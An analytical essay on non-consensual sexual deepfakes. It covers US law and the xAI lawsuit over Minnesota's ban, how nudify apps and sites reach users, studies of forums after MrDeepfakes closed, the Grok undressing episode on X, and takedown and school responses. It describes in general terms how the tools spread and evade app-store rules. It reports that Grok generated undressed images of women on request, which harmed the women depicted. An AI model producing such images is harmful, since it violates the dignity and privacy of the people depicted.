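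One objection to the Take It Down Act is that it will suppress lawful pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that platforms with only 48 hours to act would remove images without checking whether the complaint was valid. Someone could then use a false complaint to remove legitimate journalism or satire. Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but a girl's classmates can't unsee one that stayed up for a week. This is a good reason for a short deadline, though a weaker one during an election, when two days without an accurate report could matter. Penalties for false complaints and a quick appeal would answer much of the objection.

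A Minnesota law raises a harder question because it applies to tools. It bans AI technology that generates images with a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original, and it allows penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law in July 2026, days before it took effect, arguing that it unconstitutionally restricts speech.

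The technology writer Mike Masnick thinks people who use nudify apps deserve shunning, but he agrees with xAI that the ban is far too broad (Masnick 2026). American courts generally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court found that an earlier state law against sharing private sexual images met this test. That law applied only to people who deliberately shared an image without consent when they should have known that the person in it expected privacy, and it made exceptions for purposes such as journalism, medical treatment and education. The new law applies to a tool before anyone has shared an image, and it might even cover a picture that an adult wants of himself.

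The state replies that acting only after someone shares an image is too late. Federal judge Donovan Frank gave this argument some weight in September. In an order that Klasfeld (2026) quotes in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, he wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and that banning the tools was "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. The US Justice Department had supported xAI, even while enforcing the Take It Down Act.

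MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that Judge Frank had refused to suspend the law, so the state could fine companies while the case continued. He refused mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not settle the constitutional question. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

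Masnick argues that a badly drafted law doesn't help norms form and lets Elon Musk, who controls xAI, pose as a martyr for free speech. That may be too pessimistic, since legislators passed the ban almost unanimously and some people may have learned from the publicity how widely others condemn these apps. But Tankard and Paluck's participants treated a court ruling as evidence of what other people think. If the public does the same here, some people could take a ruling that strikes down the ban on free speech grounds as a sign that making the pictures is acceptable. A law that covered only images made without consent would be less likely to have that effect, because it would be more likely to survive in court.

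## Restricting tools and helping victims while norms lag

Companies that do business with nudify services can stop at any time, whatever the courts decide about Minnesota's ban. A boy who can't find an app won't make a picture that day, whether or not he thinks it would be wrong. If he does make one, his school can still limit the harm to the girl in it.

### How nudify services reach their users

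In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites where anyone could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Together, the sites averaged more than 40 million visitors a month that winter. This overstates the number of people making deepfakes, because someone who used three sites counts three times and the list includes general editing tools that lacked safeguards. Of the 163 sites accessible from Britain, only two checked that visitors were adults. Some sites charged as little as $1 a picture, and they usually offered a few free ones first.

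These services depend on ordinary companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* describes a review of 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account.

Payments are harder to trace. Many sites display the logos of familiar card companies, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payments on 28 sites and found that some card options passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A card company may then not know what its customer is buying. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's currency, which people can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to collect money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on.

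The institute also estimated how visitors reached the ten largest sites between December 2025 and February 2026:

| Route | Share of 161 million visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Even if every search engine, social network and advertiser cut these sites off, more than two-thirds of the visits could continue. But people who have never used a nudify site have to discover one first, so these routes probably account for a larger share of new users than of the visits in the table. YouTube alone sent 1.8 million visits. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted more than 25,000 of these ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised a crackdown that June. Some of the later ads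 seem to have led to scams that never produced a nude.

### Apps open to a 13-year-old

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, found that accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy could download 135 apps that the project classed as nudify apps. Researchers set up two accounts with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. They searched the app stores for 14 terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 results on AI-generated photographs of fictional women.

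Even with parental controls on, teen test accounts could reach dozens of sexualized image apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the Apple account reached 24 apps with controls and 61 without, while the Google account reached 51 with controls and 47 without. The researchers, acting as the parent, approved any app whose age rating allowed it. A real parent might have refused some, but one who trusted the ratings would have approved the same apps, and the ratings are based largely on information that developers supply.

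According to the project, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, and many people use them for ordinary editing. The project also counted apps that could put someone in a bikini or lingerie but not show them nude, and Apple disputed the nudify label for some of the 135. The figures show how widely available the apps are, but they don't measure how many deepfakes people made with them. For comparison, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites an estimate of just over $36 million for the nudify business.

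By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six, but the removed apps still worked on the test phones. A store can stop new downloads. Many of the apps probably send each photograph to a remote server for processing, and the company hosting that server could also disable the copies already on people's phones.

Developers also adapt to the stores' rules. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", so the researchers found the apps under blander names. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake feature only after installation. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Apple had already tightened its rules on hidden features in October, three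 days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment.

### What happened when MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, particularly of celebrities. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in November 2023. According to a notice on its homepage in early May 2025, a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and the site would not return. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, though nobody has confirmed a connection.

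Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on three other sites: two pornographic forums, which they call A and B, and the anonymous message board 4chan. They used a method called synthetic control. On each site they found a weighted mix of other pornographic sections whose weekly activity had matched the deepfake section's before the House vote. They then used that mix to estimate what the deepfake section would have done without the vote and the closure. Activity over the following 23 weeks was well above the estimates:

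| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan section, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake, and most seemed to be about private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

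Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity elsewhere. Some surely did move, but the increases look too large for that to explain them fully. An earlier study counted about 49,000 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, or fewer than 200 posts a week. Site A alone gained several times as many posts per week. It also gained about 2,500 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than the earlier study counted on MrDeepfakes, although people who returned after a two-month break could be counted more than once. Former viewers of MrDeepfakes may have started posting, but better AI tools are another likely cause. The comparison sections can't rule this out, because they covered other kinds of pornography, which better image generators would not be expected to increase.

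The timing is also unclear. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote, and 4chan had just come back from an 11-day outage. The study is good evidence that closing one large site didn't stop the practice from growing, but it didn't follow individual users, so it doesn't show how many moved to other sites. It also didn't measure how many people stopped seeing the 43,000 videos. For a woman in one of them, the closure might have been a great relief even if the uploader then made fakes of someone else.

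Closing a site for sharing deepfakes doesn't necessarily affect the sites that make them. Ten leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

### Casual users and committed ones

A change at one nudify company had a clearer effect. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied six Reddit forums where users promoted these apps, often for credits they could spend on more pictures. Of the 1,543 users who mentioned an app, about two-thirds also posted a referral link. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms to allow it to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. This was a single app, and some users moved to alternatives,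 but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depended on the rewards.

More committed users are harder to stop. On 4chan they mostly run free image models on their own computers, where app stores and payment companies have no control. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) finds that the two main model families they use, Stable Diffusion and Wan, lack effective protections. Users adapt a model to one person's face with a small add-on file, which can take as few as 20 photographs to train. When Civitai, a large library of such files, banned files depicting real people, users began exchanging them through file-sharing services.

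Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for a picture in the 4chan threads they studied, and only 62 received one in reply. Losing an easy app could stop many people who lack the skill or patience to set up a model. Some people do learn to make fakes themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make them. But those 71 had chosen to spend time on a forum for that purpose, and a boy who wants to make his friends laugh may be much easier to deter.

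### Grok in January 2026

Grok worked inside the social network X, so a user could reply to a woman's photograph and publicly ask the chatbot to undress her. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from roughly the two weeks before 11 January. The number of people affected is less certain. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) puts it at 3.5 million, but links to a Politico report about 3 million sexual deepfakes made in 11 days, and one woman could appear in dozens of those.

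On 9 January the company limited access to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok seemed to have stopped fulfilling them. The safeguards can't explain the whole fall, because requests had peaked before 14 January. The paywall may have helped, and some users may have lost interest as the news moved on. Still, one company could apparently shut off a very large supply of such images within days, whereas the court in Almendralejo took ten months to sentence fifteen minors.

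The restrictions did less for women who had already been targets. In late March, researchers could still find sexualised images from December on X. A request can humiliate a woman even if Grok ignores it, because it appears under her photograph. Some of the people who posted the 15,000 requests in March may not have known Grok would refuse, but others may have wanted the women and their followers to read them.

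Regulators moved more slowly. The European Union opened an investigation on 26 January, and California's attorney general opened another. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's company SpaceX over Grok's images. The prospect of such action may have hastened the company's changes in January, before regulators reached any decision.

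### How much time a restriction buys

Even a restriction that eventually fails can lengthen the adaptation buffer, Toner's term for the time before a new capability becomes widely available. She argues that governments can keep track of who has the most advanced AI systems at any given time, because those systems keep needing enormous computing clusters, but that any fixed capability gets cheaper every year and so becomes harder to restrict. Toner compares restricting a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

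The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 at the start of a school year costs about $1 by the end, and a $1,000 task falls to $1 in 2.7 years. Image and video tools may not follow the same curve. Price is also only one barrier, because a company can block a cheap capability and a new technique can suddenly make an expensive one easy. But people who need ten years to change a norm can't count on high costs to hold a capability back for that long.

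For still images, the buffer lasted roughly five years and has already ended. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, the victims were mostly famous women, and making a deepfake took skill and plenty of footage. By 2023, schoolboys in several countries could make one from a single photograph. Legislators and schools had a fairly clear warning, but most schools did little, perhaps because they didn't expect a threat to film stars to reach their pupils.

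Anthropic used a much shorter buffer specifically to let selected organisations secure their software. In April 2026 it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave those organisations access. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the participants had a head start of about two months. They can't have fixed everything, since in October researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use.

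This approach suits software because engineers can list the flaws, write a patch for each and send it to millions of computers. Norms can't be changed that way. A school can't make sure by June that its pupils will stand by a girl in a fake picture, and it might not find out whether they will until there is one. But by then it can decide who handles a report and what happens to whoever makes such a picture, tell pupils and parents, and run the anonymous poll and the pledges before anyone has a friend to defend. An employer can introduce a callback rule for payments in a week.

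The next buffer while norms adapt may be for AI companions that imitate a real person. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that such tools increasingly combine personalisation, emotional manipulation and image generation. A school could add a sentence to its rules now, barring pupils from making a sexual or romantic chatbot of someone without that person's consent. This would take almost no effort, although pupils may ignore the rule until they see such a chatbot, as most people ignored OpenAI's early warnings.

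Toner favours short delays and better forecasts to lengthen a buffer, but does not promise that the time will be enough. In the model of transition harm, delay alone may only move harm to later victims, so someone has to be responsible for using the time.

### Getting a picture taken down

Platforms find copies of a known picture by image matching. Software turns each picture into a hash, a short code designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. PDQ, a system Meta developed, uses 256-bit hashes. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, while those of a picture and its resized copy may differ in only a few. A platform can treat any picture whose hash is within about 30 bits of the known picture's hash as a match and block it before anyone sees it.

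The charity behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline runs StopNCII, a free service that creates the hash on the victim's phone. Participating companies receive the hash but not the picture, so she doesn't have to show it to a stranger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation, offers a similar service for pictures of people under 18.

Hash matching finds only copies of an image that has already been hashed. The victim needs the picture to make the hash, and the girl in Thibodaux never had it. If a boy makes a second fake from the same photograph, it gets a different hash, and making it may cost him a dollar or nothing. Matching also does little in private chats that the platform can't read, or on sites that don't take part.

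Takedown requests cover some of these gaps, but they are often slow. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, a 2024 study, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The test used pictures of invented people on one platform before the Take It Down Act, so it can't describe current practice. It does suggest that the delay was not technical, since X could remove a picture within about a day when the law gave it a strong reason to.

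Even the Act's 48-hour limit is too long to stop a picture from spreading through a school. If two pupils have seen a fake and the number who have seen it doubles every two hours, all 200 pupils in the year will have seen it in about 13 hours. Removing it on the second day could still keep strangers and future employers from seeing it, and spare the girl it depicts from finding it again.

Some sites also ignore removal requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no formal way to get anything removed from Site A. Site B generally seems to comply, and it publishes a list of more than 700 people and companies whose material it won't host. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request, but other users may have saved the picture. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread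 of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It is too early to tell whether those measures work.

### What schools and employers can do

A school can prevent some of the harm that taking a picture down comes too late to stop. It can treat a report as credible before anybody produces the picture, which would have helped in Thibodaux, where the app had deleted the evidence. Staff can write down who saw what and leave any copying to the police, because possessing a sexual image of a child may be illegal. If the girl and the boy who made the picture can't stay in the same class, the school can move him. It can also protect her marks while she is absent and give her one staff contact so that she doesn't have to tell the story repeatedly.

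In Dan's experiment, fact-checks greatly reduced the damage from a fake scandal, so the school could offer to confirm in writing that the picture is fabricated, for a sports coach or a university that has heard the rumour. The girl should decide whether to use the letter, because anyone who reads it learns that the picture exists. The school would have to be careful about promising such letters to everyone, since a pupil whose leaked photograph is real couldn't get one, and people might infer from the missing letter that the photograph is real.

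Employers can avoid this problem with a rule that applies whether or not a picture is real. A company could tell its recruiters to disregard any sexual image of a candidate, and tell staff that appearing in one will never count against them. This is the rule for jurors that could also have fixed Wells's argument, but a company can enforce it on a hiring panel more easily than a society can on its members. A recruiter who privately thinks less of the candidate would need another reason to reject her.

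Helplines can take over the search for copies so victims don't have to keep looking at them. In the Australian survey, more teenage victims told a chatbot than told a professional or a helpline, so AI companies could also design chatbots to direct victims to a matching service and a person who can help.

These measures are cheap and sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Researchers could compare victims at schools with and without a plan, and ask them six months later about missed lessons, lost friends and anxiety. Counting removed pictures would be easier but would miss these harms, because a girl can lose her friends over a picture even if the platform deletes it the same day.

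### Restriction or resilience

Sherman, who directs campaigns for the feminist group UltraViolet, thinks technology companies will do the bare minimum unless state attorneys general force them to do more. San Francisco's city attorney has already sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple's rule change after the Tech Transparency Project's enquiry suggests outside pressure can work. Medeiros and colleagues want stricter regulation of payment processors, model libraries and file-sharing services, and think the law should also cover people who teach others to make the pictures.

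Others would put more effort into helping society cope. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Bernardi and colleagues argued that restrictions also get harder to sustain. Once a nudify model runs on an ordinary laptop, enforcing a complete ban would mean checking what people do on their own computers, which few would accept.

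The argument against restriction is strongest for catastrophic threats. Toner is concerned with attacks so destructive that one success could be a disaster, so a restriction that stops nine attackers out of ten may still fail. But stopping nine out of ten boys from making sexual deepfakes would spare most of the girls they would have targeted, so a restriction can be worth having even if it is partial or temporary. And since a fake seems to do some harm even when nobody believes it, preventing fakes would still help after viewers learn to distrust them.

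Restricting tools also burdens lawful users. Fashion companies use the kind of clothes-changing tools that can also undress people. An app store that blocks searches for "deepfake" may hide apps that detect deepfakes. Civitai lost its card payments in 2025, which probably inconvenienced people who made landscapes with it as well as those who made nudes. Restrictions do little harm to lawful users when an app only undresses people, but much more when it is a general image editor. For an editor, blocking the particular use, as X eventually did with Grok, makes more sense than removing the whole tool.

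Some restrictions can also show people what others think. A boy who searches for a nudify app and gets an empty page doesn't learn why the search was blocked, and he may just try "face swap" instead. The search engine could show him a message that making a nude of someone without their consent is abuse, and that most people condemn it. A private message can't create common knowledge, but it might correct his idea of what is normal. X first responded to the Grok scandal by limiting the tool to subscribers. That made undressing women look like a premium feature, and may have taught people that it was acceptable.

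People probably learn nothing from image matching, because those it stops from seeing a picture never find out that the picture existed. But if a teacher visibly supports a victim by walking into class with her on her first day back and teaching the lesson as usual, 30 pupils see how an adult treats someone in a fake picture, and each sees that the others saw it too.
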